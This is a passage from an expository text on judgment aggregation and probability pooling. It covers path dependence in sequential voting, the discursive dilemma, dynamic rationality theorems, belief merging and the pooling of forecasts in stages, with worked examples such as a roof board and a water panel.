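Each result overrides a two-to-one majority on the last proposition. The third order is especially odd, because the board decides not to replace the roof and infers from this that the roof is safe, although most members think it is unsafe. The rule makes more sense if the board takes more basic questions first, settling the condition of the roof before deciding what to do about it. List allows for this by interpreting the sequence as an order of either time or priority.

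All three results are suitable inputs for the building committee, but the committee may face the same problem. If three boards have the same split of opinion and each votes in a different one of these orders, they will send the committee the chair's, treasurer's and surveyor's judgment sets, the same profile that each board started with.

List showed that two orders can produce opposite verdicts on a proposition if and only if the group's initial views contain one consistent set of propositions that implies it and another that implies its negation. Someone who knows these sets can get either verdict by putting the propositions in the set that implies it first. Because those propositions are consistent with one another, the group accepts them all, and the verdict follows. For the roof board, one set contains p and p → q, which together imply q, and the other contains the negation of q, since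 the majority rejects q.

A milder form of path dependence occurs when the initial views are consistent but omit something they imply. If the nine-member board votes on q first, q fails to get seven votes and the board has no verdict on it, but if the board first accepts p and p → q, it must accept q.

An individual can avoid both forms by holding consistent views and accepting what they imply, but not everyone manages this. List imagines someone who is inclined to believe that young people should be free to plan their own lives and that this rules out compulsory national service, but also that national service reduces crime and that this justifies making it compulsory. The person's conclusion depends on which pair of beliefs they consider first. *Framing as Path Dependence* (Gold and List 2004) applies the model to framing effects, in which the way a problem is presented changes what people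 choose.

A group's results can depend on the order in which it votes on the questions, even if each member's views are consistent. List proved that a group cannot guarantee results that are both complete and independent of the order if it applies the same anonymous voting rule to each proposition and allows its members to hold any consistent views. Whoever sets the order therefore has power over the outcome. A chair who knows how the roof board will vote can obtain any of the three results by choosing which question comes last.

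A fixed order removes that power but leaves an incentive to misreport. Suppose the board always votes on p, then p → q, then q. The treasurer opposes a new roof and can see that the first two votes will force one. By pretending to believe that the roof is safe, the treasurer can defeat p, which leaves the board free to reject q by majority vote. List proved that no member gains by misreporting if the outcome does not depend on the order, provided that extra support never hurts a proposition and members prefer results closer to their own views. Even when the outcome does depend on the order, a member may be unable to manipulate it, because one vote may not be enough to change any decision.

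### When a group must stand by its past judgments

Pettit argued that a group with lasting goals has to treat its past judgments as constraints on new ones. Other people cannot rely on a group's word, or hold it to account, if it contradicts itself whenever a new majority forms. List gives related reasons for letting earlier decisions prevail. The law may require a court to follow precedent, a government that abandons its commitments may lose credibility, and some decisions are too difficult or expensive to reverse.

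The objection is that the group may end up holding a view that most, or even all, of its members reject. List adapts an example from Pettit in which three ministers vote on higher spending for education, health and defence, and on higher taxes. They agree that the government can afford two of the spending increases without raising taxes, but not all three.

| | Education | Health | Defence | Higher taxes |
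|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minister 1 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Minister 2 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Minister 3 | no | yes | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | no |

If the government votes on spending first, it approves all three increases and must then raise taxes, which every minister opposes. If it rules out higher taxes first and then considers spending in the order shown, it must reject the defence increase.

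Grossi and Pigozzi report that the economist Klaus Nehring discussed a court case with the same pattern. The defendant must pay damages only if there was a duty of care, the defendant was negligent, and the negligence caused the harm. Each of three judges finds a different two conditions met, so a majority accepts each condition although every judge would dismiss the claim. Nehring argued that the court may rightly override its members' unanimous verdict if the conditions are independent and the judges' views on them contain all the relevant information.

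This defence depends on how reliable the judges are. Suppose each condition initially has an even chance of being met, and each judge independently assesses each condition correctly with probability c. After a two-to-one vote in favour, the probability that the condition is met is c, so the probability that all three are met is c³. If the judges are right 90 per cent of the time, the probability that the defendant is liable is 73 per cent. If they are right 70 per cent of the time, it is 34 per cent, and the unanimous verdict is more likely to be correct. The two verdicts are equally likely to be correct when the judges are right about 79 per cent of the time.

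Nehring also distinguished groups whose members share responsibility for a decision from groups whose members share an interest in its outcome, and he thought unanimity should prevail in the second kind. The objection is therefore stronger against the ministers' tax rise than against the court's verdict, at least if the ministers are saying what they want rather than judging a question of fact.

### What each rule passes on

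In the premise-based procedure, the board takes majority votes on propositions chosen as premises and derives the rest from the results. This is a special case of sequential voting in which the premises come first. In the conclusion-based procedure, the board votes only on the conclusion. Distance-based rules settle all the propositions together by selecting the consistent judgment set closest to the members' sets.

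| Rule | What the roof board sends | What it discards |
|---|---|---|
| Premise-based | yes to p, p → q and q | Members' votes on q |
| Conclusion-based | no to q | Members' views on p and p → q |
| Distance-based | a three-way tie | How many members accepted each proposition |

The premise-based result can go straight into another round, but the building committee will not learn that most of the board opposed a new roof. Someone must also decide which propositions are premises, which is not always obvious.

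The conclusion-based result is an incomplete judgment set, so the committee cannot use it in a rule that needs views on all three propositions. The committee also cannot tell whether the board thinks the roof is safe or prefers to repair it. This may not matter if the committee only wants to know whether the board supports a new roof.

Grossi and Pigozzi report that premise-based voting is generally better at finding the truth than a majority vote on the conclusion. Suppose a defendant is liable if two conditions hold, and both do. If each judge independently has a 60 per cent chance of recognising each condition, a judge accepts both only 36 per cent of the time. In a large court, a majority would then almost certainly accept each condition but reject liability.

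If distance is again the number of propositions on which two judgment sets differ, the four consistent sets have these distances from the roof board's members, with p, p → q and q in that order:

| Possible result | Chair | Treasurer | Surveyor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes, yes, yes | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| yes, no, no | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| no, yes, no | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| no, yes, yes | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 |

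The members' three judgment sets tie for first place, so the board must either send all three or break the tie. The different voting orders produced the same three sets. When applied to rankings instead of propositions, this rule is Kemeny's rule. Slavkovik (2016), in *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation*, warns that aggregating judgments takes a lot of computation, which matters when the list of propositions is long.

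If the building committee wants to match a flat vote, the boards can send their vote counts for each proposition. The roof board would report two to one for p, two to one for p → q, and two to one against q. The committee can add these to the other boards' counts and then apply any of the three rules, or decide the propositions one at a time in an agreed order. Even the distance-based rule needs only these counts, because the total distance from a possible result is the number of votes that disagree with it, added over the propositions. But the committee still has to choose the rule, and a board's majority judgments may be inconsistent, as the roof board's are.

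### Estimates that must satisfy an equation

The same problem arises with numbers. In an example from *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026), three experts forecast a country's productivity per worker, number of workers and gross domestic product (GDP). They agree that GDP is the product of the other two.

| | Productivity (thousand euros) | Workers (millions) | GDP (billion euros) |
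|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 116 | 25 | 2,900 |
| Expert 2 | 87 | 39 | 3,393 |
| Expert 3 | 106 | 26 | 2,756 |
| Median | 106 | 26 | 2,900 |
| Average | 103 | 30 | about 3,016 |

Every expert's figures satisfy the equation, but neither the medians nor the averages do. Multiplying median productivity by median employment gives a GDP of 2,756 billion euros, 144 billion below the median GDP estimate. Multiplying the averages gives 3,090 billion, about 74 billion above the average GDP estimate, because the expert who expects the most workers also expects the lowest productivity.

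A ministry that receives the medians can make the equation hold again by keeping any two and recalculating the third. It can lower GDP to 2,756 billion euros, raise employment to about 27.4 million, or raise productivity to about 111,500 euros. As with the roof board, the result depends on which figure the ministry treats as last.

Geometric means would solve this particular problem. For three estimates, the geometric mean is the cube root of their product. The geometric means of the experts' estimates are about 102,300 euros, 29.4 million workers and 3,004 billion euros, which satisfy the equation apart from rounding. But if the panel also forecast the components of GDP, their geometric means would generally not add up to the geometric mean for GDP.

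Dietrich and List prove that no rule can avoid the difficulty in general while meeting six conditions. The rule must accept every combination of consistent estimates, return consistent estimates, and treat all members alike. When a panel splits between two sets of estimates, the rule must treat both sets alike. Its result for each variable must depend only on the estimates of that variable, and its overall result must not change if another member adopts that result. The theorem applies whenever three or more variables are connected so that some values conflict only when taken together.

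The only condition the median does not guarantee is consistency. Averages also fail the last condition. If half the panel estimates 10 and the other half 20, the average is 15, but it rises if someone who estimated 10 moves to 15. Averages are also open to manipulation, because a member who thinks the result is too low can raise it by inflating their estimate, whereas inflating an estimate already above the median does not change the median.

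Dietrich and List conclude that the median performs reasonably well, though imperfectly. If members judge independently, and each is less than 50% likely to overestimate a variable and less than 50% likely to underestimate it, the median becomes more accurate as the group grows. In the limit, it is almost certain to be correct on every variable, and therefore consistent, but a panel of three is far from that limit. Dietrich and List call these assumptions very unrealistic, since experts share evidence that may mislead them all. Under weaker assumptions, larger groups still do better, but their accuracy usually levels off below certainty.

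Medians are always consistent if the experts can be ordered so that their estimates of every variable rise or stay level from one expert to the next. The middle expert's estimates are then the medians. The three experts above cannot be ordered this way, because Expert 2 gives the lowest productivity figure and the highest employment figure. When no such order exists, Dietrich and List suggest taking medians only for the basic variables and calculating the rest from them, which here gives a GDP of 2,756 billion euros. They warn that it may be unclear which variables are basic in a system as interconnected as the economy or the climate.

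Another drawback of medians is that when panels report in stages, the median of their medians can differ from the median of all the individual estimates. Suppose the members of three panels estimate employment, in millions, as 20, 30 and 31; 21, 30 and 32; and 20, 21 and 22. The panel medians are 30, 30 and 21, so the median of the medians is 30, but the median of all nine estimates is 22. The next panel can calculate the overall average from each panel's average and size, but it generally needs the individual estimates to find the exact overall median.

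## A panel that learns a new fact

The roof board's evidence stayed the same while it voted, but most panels keep learning after they reach a view. When a panel learns a new fact, the members can revise their own judgments and vote again, or the panel can revise its existing collective judgment without consulting them. In *Dynamically rational judgment aggregation*, Dietrich and List (2024) asked whether any reasonable rule gives the same answer both ways.

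Their three-person example fits a panel that advises a town on its water supply. The panel judges three propositions:

- p: The reservoir is below its safe level.
- p → q: If the reservoir were below that level, the town would run short of water this summer.
- q: The town will run short of water this summer.

The roof board used the conditional of classical logic, under which anyone who rejects p → q must accept p. Here the conditional is about what would happen if p were true, so a person can reject both p and p → q. The only inconsistent combination is accepting p and p → q while rejecting q.

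At first, nobody thinks the reservoir is low. The engineer expects a shortage anyway, because the pipes leak. The hydrologist expects none, but thinks a low reservoir would cause one. The mayor also expects none, and thinks the town's wells would make up for a low reservoir. Then a gauge shows that the reservoir is low.

| Answers to p, p → q, q | Before the reading | After the reading |
|---|---|---|
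| Engineer | no, no, yes | yes, no, yes |
| Hydrologist | no, yes, no | yes, yes, yes |
| Mayor | no, no, no | yes, no, no |
| Majority of the members | no, no, no | yes, no, yes |
| Earlier majority, revised | | yes, no, no |

The engineer and the mayor only need to change their answer to p. The hydrologist must also give up the conditional or predict a shortage, and Dietrich and List assume that people hold on to the conditional. In a new vote, the panel therefore predicts a shortage by two to one. If the panel instead revises its earlier judgment, it still predicts no shortage, because it rejected the conditional and so has no reason to change its answer to q.

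The clash arises whichever belief the hydrologist gives up. Suppose the mayor had accepted both the conditional and the shortage, and the hydrologist drops the conditional after the reading. The revised collective judgment keeps the conditional, which the earlier majority accepted, but only the mayor supports it in a new vote.

The building committee needed only vote counts, but this panel must also know which answers came from the same person to work out its new vote. Before the reading, the conditional and the shortage each had one supporter. If the hydrologist had accepted both and the others had accepted neither, the counts would have been the same, but both routes would have predicted no shortage.

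### No rule that votes proposition by proposition

A revision operator is a function that takes a judgment set J and a learnt proposition p and returns a new judgment set, written J|p. Dietrich and List place three conditions on it:

- *Success*: J|p contains p, so people accept what they learn.
- *Conservativeness*: if J already contains p, then J|p = J, so people change nothing when they hear no news.
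- *Rationality preservation*: if J is complete and consistent, and p is not a contradiction, then J|p is also complete and consistent.

One such operator chooses the complete and consistent judgment set that contains p and differs from J on the fewest propositions, with a rule for breaking ties. The members of the water panel revised their judgments this way.

The standard theory of belief revision, AGM, is named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. It allows someone with a view on every question to become undecided after a surprise, so Dietrich and List accept that rationality preservation may look too demanding by AGM's standards. They still require it, in effect as a closure condition on revision, because most voting rules accept only complete and consistent judgment sets, and members who became undecided could not vote again.

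A voting rule F is dynamically rational if, for every learnt proposition p,

F(J₁|p, …, Jₙ|p) = F(J₁, …, Jₙ)|p

whenever F accepts both the original and the revised judgment sets. The left side is a new vote after everyone has revised, and the right side is the old result, revised. Dietrich and List prove that no rule is dynamically rational for any operator of this kind if the list of propositions has a minimally inconsistent set of three or more and the rule meets five conditions. Two of these are universal domain and systematicity, as in List and Pettit's theorem. The other three are:

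- *Non-imposition*: its result is not the same whatever the members think.
- *Monotonicity*: extra support for an accepted proposition never overturns it.
- *Non-oligarchy*: there is no fixed set of members such that the group accepts exactly what they all accept.

Majority voting meets all five, and so does any other quota short of unanimity, as long as it is the same for every proposition. The theorem does not require the collective judgments to be consistent or complete.

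The roof board illustrates the proof. Its majority accepted p and p → q but rejected q. Suppose an inspector now confirms p, that the roof is unsafe. The board, the chair and the treasurer already accept p, so by conservativeness their judgments stay the same. The surveyor, who thought the roof was sound, must now accept p and so give up either p → q or the rejection of q. Each had only two supporters, including the surveyor, so one of them loses its majority in a new vote.

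The general proof uses winning coalitions, the sets of members whose support is enough for acceptance. Dynamic rationality implies that all the members together are a winning coalition. If they all accept p, learning p changes nobody's judgment, so the group must already accept p. Dynamic rationality also prevents the group from accepting both a proposition and its negation, so any two winning coalitions share a member. If there were only one smallest winning coalition, its members would be oligarchs, so a rule without oligarchs must have two, C and D, neither of which can lose a member and still win. Dietrich and List construct judgments in which the group accepts p and another proposition, r. When the members outside C learn p, they have to give up r, which leaves only the members common to C and D supporting it. Those members are not a winning coalition, so a new vote rejects r, although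 conservativeness requires the group to keep it.

One could fairly object to applying conservativeness to the board's judgments, because they were inconsistent to begin with and the board should have repaired them when the inspector reported. But the water panel's two routes disagree even though every judgment set in the example is consistent. If the collective judgments must also be consistent and complete, dictatorships are the only systematic rules left on almost all the usual lists of propositions, even if the operator need not preserve rationality.

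A group could avoid the clash by voting only once. It could vote before any news arrives and then revise only the collective judgment, or it could wait until all the news is in. Dietrich and List object that the first method cuts the group's view off from what its members now think, and that the second leaves the group without a view in the meantime. News may also keep arriving, so there is no natural time to vote. And anyone who controls the timing can control the result. For example, the chair of a water panel can circulate the gauge reading before the vote to get a warning, or after it to avoid one.

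### Revising only the premises

The most practical of Dietrich and List's solutions gives up systematicity. The group uses the premise-based procedure, and everyone revises in a way that matches it, adjusting their answer to each premise separately and then deriving their conclusions again.

In the contract case, the court's premises are whether the contract was valid and whether it was breached. When the judges learn a new fact, either it changes no judge's answer on a given premise, so the vote stays the same, or it brings every judge to the same answer, so the vote is unanimous. Revising the court's earlier answers in light of the fact gives the same results on the premises, and therefore the same conclusion, because the conclusion is derived from the premises either way. This requires that learning the same fact twice has no further effect, and that the court adopts any answer on a premise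 that all its judges share.

In the contract case the premises are independent of each other and settle the conclusion, so the court's judgments are also complete and consistent. The water panel's premises do not settle its conclusion. If p and p → q are the premises, both routes accept p, reject p → q and have no view on q. The engineer expected a shortage because of the leaking pipes, but after the gauge reading she can derive nothing about q from her premises, so she has no view on it either. The two routes now agree, but only because the engineer has lost a belief without any evidence against it.

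Dietrich and List acknowledge that this kind of revision meets only weaker versions of their conditions. It guarantees that people accept a newly learnt premise, but not a newly learnt conclusion. A court that learns from a reliable source that the defendant is liable may still find otherwise, because its judges derive their verdict from the premises. A reminder of a known premise may also change a conclusion, if someone had not yet worked out what followed from it. Dietrich and List leave open how serious these drawbacks are.

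Majority voting can also be dynamically rational if the members' views are similar enough in structure. Suppose the propositions can be arranged from left to right so that each member accepts an unbroken stretch of them. With an odd number of members, the majority then accepts the same propositions as the middle member. If learning a fact shifts each member's stretch only as far as necessary, the same person remains in the middle. Dietrich and List regard most of the other ways they found around the problem as contrived. Dynamic rationality is easier to achieve with probabilities, because one familiar way of averaging them gives the same result whether the fact is learned before or after averaging.

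### Merging what has already been merged

Members of a panel may also leave some questions open. *Logic Based Merging* (Konieczny and Pino Pérez, 2011) reviews methods that allow this, called belief merging. Each source supplies a belief base, a set of statements that it accepts, and the result must satisfy a condition called an integrity constraint. Revision gives one piece of information precedence over another, whereas merging treats all the sources as equally reliable and gives precedence only to the constraint.

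In their example, four co-owners of a block of flats are considering a swimming pool, a tennis court and a car park. The constraint is that building two or more will raise the rent significantly. Owners 1 and 2 want all three and do not mind a rent increase. Owner 3 wants nothing built and no increase. Owner 4 wants the tennis court and the car park without an increase, and has no view on the pool.

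A distance-based method describes each outcome by four yes-or-no answers, one for each facility and one for the rent. The distance between an outcome and an owner is the smallest number of answers that would have to change to satisfy that owner. Gauwin, Konieczny and Marquis, in *Conciliation through Iterated Belief Merging*, give the distances for every outcome, including these:

| Outcome | Owner 1 | Owner 2 | Owner 3 | Owner 4 | Total |
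|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, higher rent | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Court and car park, higher rent | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Court only, same rent | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Car park only, same rent | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Nothing, same rent | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 8 |

If the owners choose the smallest total distance, they build everything. If they make the worst-off owner's distance as small as possible, and then the next worst-off owner's, they build either the court or the car park. Konieczny and Pino Pérez call the first kind of method a majority operator, because enough identical bases always prevail. They call the second kind an arbitration operator, which is meant to satisfy each person as far as possible.

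Now suppose the owners meet in pairs, each pair chooses the outcomes with the smallest total, and a joint meeting merges the two results by the same method. Owners 1 and 2 report that they want everything built at a higher rent. Owners 3 and 4 report three equally good outcomes, all without a rent increase: build nothing, only the court, or only the car park. Of the 12 outcomes that the constraint allows, eight tie for first place at the joint meeting. In all eight, the owners build a tennis court, a car park, or both, but the eight outcomes have nothing else in common.

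The pairs were the same size, so unequal weights did not cause this. Dropping the pool from the plan to build everything moves the plan one point further from each of owners 1 and 2 and one point closer to owner 3, so the total distance over all four owners rises from 5 to 6. The joint meeting has only one base from owners 1 and 2, so it counts one point against the change and one in favour, and the two plans tie. The pairs could have prevented this by reporting their total distance from each of the 12 outcomes, since adding those totals gives the same result as merging all four bases at once.

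Konieczny and Pino Pérez include a version of reinforcement among their conditions for merging. The owners' method meets this condition, but the condition applies only when the subgroups' results are compatible, and the two pairs' results are not.

Gauwin and colleagues studied groups that merge their members' beliefs, have each member revise their own beliefs by the merged base, and repeat both steps until nothing changes. In their example, three professors are deciding whether a new colleague should be a good researcher, an experienced teacher or a good manager. Professor A does not want a teacher and would accept a researcher, a manager or someone who is both. Professor B wants either a pure researcher or a pure teacher, and Professor C wants someone with all three strengths.

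The professors merge their views by minimizing the largest distance between the merged view and any professor's own. The result is that the candidate should have exactly two of the three strengths, which allows three combinations. If everyone gives this result precedence over their own views, each professor adopts whichever of these combinations are closest to their original view. All three are one change away from what B and C each wanted, so B and C adopt the whole result. A can keep part of the original view, and now wants a researcher who is also a manager. B and C accept that combination too, so the professors agree on it.

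No new evidence led to this agreement. B and C gave up their own views after the first round, while part of A's view survived and broke a three-way tie. Gauwin and colleagues found that such procedures need not end in agreement. If members give their own beliefs precedence, the process always stops, but they reach a consensus only if their beliefs were compatible from the start. Gauwin and colleagues conjectured, but did not prove, that the process also stops if members give the group's beliefs precedence. They also found that repeated merging can violate conditions that a single round satisfies, and concluded that iteration does not produce better merging operators.

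### Keeping earlier messages

Revision is a special case of merging, with one person's beliefs as the only source and the new fact as the constraint. Each new fact therefore overrides what the person believed before. That is reasonable if later information is more reliable, but not if it arrives in a random order.

Schwind and Konieczny, in *Non-Prioritized Iterated Revision*, propose storing every message and merging the whole sequence again whenever another arrives. The merging ignores the order of the messages, so the result doesn't depend on it. In their simplest example, one person has heard p once and another has heard it five times, and both believe p. If each then hears not-p once, the first should become undecided and the second should still believe p. Storing only the current belief isn't enough to distinguish these two cases, and neither is storing a ranking of possibilities, since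 both people rank p above not-p. Schwind and Konieczny prove that rankings cannot support order-independent merging of this kind.

They also describe Yuko, who asks her friends about two products. One friend recommends the first product and another the second. Six then advise against both, and finally two recommend both. Under three existing methods that update a ranking, the last two friends change Yuko's mind, however many friends advised against both products before them. The order of the replies can also change the result under all three methods. Under one of them, Yuko rejects both products if she hears the two single recommendations and then three friends who advise against both, but she favours both if those three reply first.

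Under distance-based merging with totals, Yuko still rejects both products after all ten replies, and it would take six recommendations of both to outweigh the six against. She only needs to store a running total for each of the four possibilities, not the messages themselves. However, neither the totals nor the sequence of messages records where the friends got their opinions. If five of the six negative replies just repeated the other one, merging would count one opinion six times.

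Storing messages means giving up a disputed principle of iterated revision, under which a later message entirely cancels any earlier one it contradicts. Schwind and Konieczny recall the example of a circuit with an adder and a multiplier. Someone learns in a single message that both work, and then learns that the adder is broken. Under the principle, they must also forget that the multiplier works. Of the merging methods that Schwind and Konieczny consider, only one satisfies the principle, and it treats every outcome that does not fully satisfy a message as equally far from it. Learning that the adder is broken seems to be no reason to forget that the multiplier works, unless it also casts doubt on whoever sent the first message.

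Several new facts may also arrive at once. In *Parallel Belief Revision via Order Aggregation*, Chandler and Booth (2025) use rules for aggregating orderings to extend one-at-a-time revision to this case.

### News as a more credible source

Maynard-Reid and Shoham showed in 2001, before the robot example, that AGM revision is the fusion of a novice's beliefs with an expert's. The robot's technician can serve as the expert. Before the technician reports, a centre that trusts the manager more than the programmer ranks no fault first, then overload only, then crash only, then crash and overload.

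Under AGM revision, the centre learns from the technician that there has been a crash and adopts the most likely possibility that includes one, which is a crash without an overload. Fusion gives the same answer, because the technician's opinion takes priority and the centre's earlier ranking orders the possibilities that opinion leaves tied. Both methods require information about what a person would believe in other circumstances, which a judgment set omits because it lists only what the person accepts now. Maynard-Zhang and Lehmann use belief states, which include both.

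The two approaches differ when a second report arrives. AGM revision gives precedence to the latest information, so if the manager's outdated report that the feedback system is working arrived last, the centre would believe it. In fusion, the manager ranks below the technician regardless of when the report arrives. Hearing the report twice also makes no difference, because the manager is already among the centre's sources.

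Keeping the sources also brings together the two routes that disagreed for the water panel. Let S₁, S₂ and S₃ be the sets of sources behind three agents' beliefs, and let e be the source of the new fact. If the agents learn the fact first and then fuse their beliefs, the combined set of sources is

(S₁ ∪ {e}) ∪ (S₂ ∪ {e}) ∪ (S₃ ∪ {e}) = S₁ ∪ S₂ ∪ S₃ ∪ {e}

The agents end up with the same set of sources whether they fuse before or after learning the fact. Their fused beliefs are therefore the same, since these depend only on which sources are in the set and how they rank. Dietrich and List's theorem does not rule this out, because it concerns rules that receive only the members' judgments. The labels of a pedigreed belief state let the agents get the same result without forwarding every source's beliefs.

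This does not solve the water panel's voting problem, because fusion does not count the members' judgments as votes. Three experts who rely on the same gauge count as one source, and fusion ignores any skill they have in interpreting it. A new fact is certain to prevail only if its source outranks all the others. If two gauges of equal rank disagree, the panel records a conflict instead of replacing the earlier reading with the later one.

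Everyone must also agree on how to rank the sources, but a real panel may not know the ranking. *Who's the Expert?* (Singleton and Booth, 2022) studies what to believe after a series of reports when each source's expertise is unknown and may vary by topic.

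## Forecasters who pool probabilities in stages

Panels that report probabilities instead of yes-or-no judgments can average them without producing a cycle or a contradiction. But as with the friends who rated a flat, averaging in stages can change the result. Suppose three forecasters put the chance of a flood this winter at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9. The average is 0.5, but if two of them average their figures first and the third then joins with equal weight, the result depends on who met first:

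| First pair | Their average | Average with the third forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 0.2 and 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.475 |
| 0.4 and 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.425 |

Whoever joins last has half the influence, and the other two have a quarter each. A town that builds flood defences only if the chance is above 0.5 would build them in one of these three cases. The friends' remedy works here too. "0.3, from two forecasters" combines with 0.9 to give 0.5, and the other two pairs' reports also give 0.5 when combined with the remaining forecast.

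### Why a compromise depends on grouping

Plain averaging is not the only rule with this problem. Let m(x, y) be the single figure that a rule returns for forecasts x and y, and suppose that it always lies strictly between them when they differ. If the rule were both idempotent and associative, then

m(x, m(x, y)) = m(m(x, x), y) = m(x, y)

Associativity gives m(x, m(x, y)) = m(m(x, x), y), and idempotence reduces the right side to m(x, y). If x and y differ, m(x, y) differs from x, so m(x, m(x, y)) must lie strictly between x and m(x, y). It therefore cannot equal m(x, y), which is a contradiction.

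A designer therefore has to give up one of these properties or send more than a bare probability:

- *Give up associativity*: the office averages the original forecasts all at once and does not allow stages.
- *Give up idempotence*: two identical forecasts may combine into a different one.
- *Give up compromise*: for example, each office passes on the highest risk that anyone reports. Grouping then makes no difference, but one alarmist decides the result.
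- *Carry weights*: each forecast travels with a number that records how much stands behind it.

Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, treat a forecast as a pair (p, w), a probability and a weight, and add the weights when forecasts combine. The proof above doesn't apply to these pairs because combining (0.4, 1) with itself gives (0.4, 2), which has the same probability but a different weight.

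For questions with two possible outcomes, suppose a pooling rule is commutative, associative and continuous, leaves a shared probability unchanged, and moves towards a forecast as that forecast's share of the weight grows. Any such rule converts the probabilities with an increasing function g, takes their weighted average, and converts the result back. The rule gives the ordinary average if g leaves probabilities unchanged, and a geometric average if g turns them into log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). This finding builds on a 1930 theorem by the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, which characterised averages of this type. One of its conditions is that some of the numbers can each be replaced with the average of that group without changing the overall average.

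Weighting each panel's average by its number of members reliably gives the correct overall average only if the panels do not overlap. If three forecasters say 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, and one panel contains the first two while another contains the last two, the panels report averages of 0.3 and 0.65, each with a weight of 2. These combine to 0.475 instead of 0.5 because the middle forecaster counts twice. To prevent this, the panels would have to name their members.

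### Three ways to pool

Pooling means combining several probability distributions into one. *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (Koliander, El-Laham and colleagues, 2022) surveys many pooling rules, three of which matter most here. Let p₁(o), …, pₙ(o) be the probabilities that n forecasters give to an outcome o. In the first two formulas, the weights w₁, …, wₙ sum to one. The constant c makes the pooled probabilities sum to one.

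- *Linear pooling* takes a weighted average: p(o) = w₁p₁(o) + … + wₙpₙ(o).
- *Geometric pooling* multiplies the probabilities after raising each to the power of its weight: p(o) = c × p₁(o)^w₁ × … × pₙ(o)^wₙ.
- *Multiplicative pooling* multiplies the probabilities and divides out all but one copy of the prior p₀, which is what the forecasters believed before they saw any evidence: p(o) = c × p₁(o) × … × pₙ(o) / p₀(o)ⁿ⁻¹. If the prior treats all outcomes alike, it drops out.

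Neyman and Roughgarden describe a meteorologist whose three weather models give probabilities of 10, 25 and 70 per cent that a hurricane will hit Miami. With equal weights, linear pooling gives 35 per cent and geometric pooling about 31. Multiplicative pooling with an even prior gives about 8.

In *Every pooling rule has its world*, Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) asked when each rule gives the correct probability. Linear pooling is correct if exactly one of several cases applies and the weights are the probabilities of those cases, as when a weather office does not know which of two storms a report describes. Geometric pooling is correct if the forecasters all repeat the same evidence, and multiplicative pooling is correct if they have independent evidence and start from the same prior.

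It can be hard to notice that a group is using the wrong rule. If two forecasters report 0.3 and 0.8, the three rules give 0.55, 0.57 and 0.63, all of which make the event more likely than not. Tammet and colleagues point out that checking only such yes-or-no verdicts cannot distinguish the rules. The difference matters more if the office passes on the number, because the next office will combine it with others.

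The choice of pooling rule can also depend on how the client pays. A proper scoring rule pays a forecaster based on the forecast and the outcome, so that honest reports maximise expected pay. Neyman and Roughgarden match each such payment rule with a pooling rule. The best-known quadratic payment rule is matched with linear pooling, and a rule that pays the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome is matched with geometric pooling. A forecaster who hires experts and pays each a share under the client's payment rule maximises their own worst-case profit by using the matching pooling rule.

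### Separate and shared evidence

With an even prior and two outcomes, multiplicative pooling multiplies the forecasters' odds. Multiplication is commutative and associative, so the result does not depend on how forecasters are grouped, and no weights need to be passed from one stage to the next. However, the method is not idempotent, so pooling identical forecasts can change them. Two forecasts of 0.7 become 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or about 0.84.

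This increase is right if the forecasters have separate evidence. Suppose two witnesses did not see each other, and each correctly identifies a car as blue or green 70 per cent of the time. If the car was equally likely to be either colour and both say it was blue, the probability that it was blue is 0.84. Neyman and Roughgarden similarly question whether pooling should always be idempotent, since two experts who reach the same low probability from different evidence may justify an even lower one.

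If the second witness only heard the first one's account, the right answer is still 0.7, and multiplying the odds counts the same evidence twice. Repeated pooling makes this error worse. If one report of 0.7 reaches someone by five routes and they multiply the odds each time, they get about 0.99.

The prior can also count twice. Suppose both forecasters know only that it rains on 70 per cent of days in a certain month. Multiplying their odds would again give 0.84, without any further evidence. Dividing out one copy of the prior odds restores 0.7. This correction works at every stage as long as every panel knows and uses the same prior.

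Most forecasters share some but not all of their evidence. If two forecasters start at even odds, shared evidence doubles those odds, and each has private evidence that triples them, both will report odds of 6 to 1. The correct combined odds are 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 to 1. Multiplicative pooling gives 36 to 1 because it counts the shared evidence twice, and geometric pooling gives 6 to 1 because it averages the effects of the private evidence instead of multiplying them. The correct odds can't be worked out from the reports alone, since both forecasters would also have reported 6 to 1 if all or none of their evidence had been shared.

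Forecasting tournaments have used an intermediate method called extremising, which averages the log-odds and multiplies the result by a factor greater than one. Tammet and colleagues cite studies in which this improved the scores. But in a staged procedure, each office might extremise a result that another has already extremised. If four forecasters all report 0.7 and the factor is 1.5, pooling them at once gives about 0.78. If they form two pairs, and each pair extremises before a central office does so again, the result is about 0.87. The pairs should send plain averages, and only the central office should extremise.

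Even knowing how much each pair of arguments has in common may not be enough to combine their probabilities correctly. Tammet and colleagues show this for automated reasoning, where a conclusion may have several proofs that rest on the same uncertain premises. Suppose, for example, that each premise independently holds with probability 1/2, and each of three proofs needs two premises. In one case, all three proofs share one premise and each has another of its own. In the other, each proof uses a different pair from only three premises. In both cases, every proof has probability 1/4, and any two proofs hold together with probability 1/8. But the probability that at least one proof holds is 7/16 in the first case and 1/2 in the second. Tammet and colleagues therefore keep the identities of the premises with each proof, so the program can count each premise once.

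### Learning before and after pooling

The water panel could revise its members' judgments before or after voting, and no reasonable rule that voted proposition by proposition could guarantee the same answer. Pooling raises the same question. Suppose a lost parcel is in the north, east or south depot, and two experts give these probabilities:

| | North | East | South |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
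| Second expert | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Linear pool | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.5 |
| Geometric pool | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.51 |

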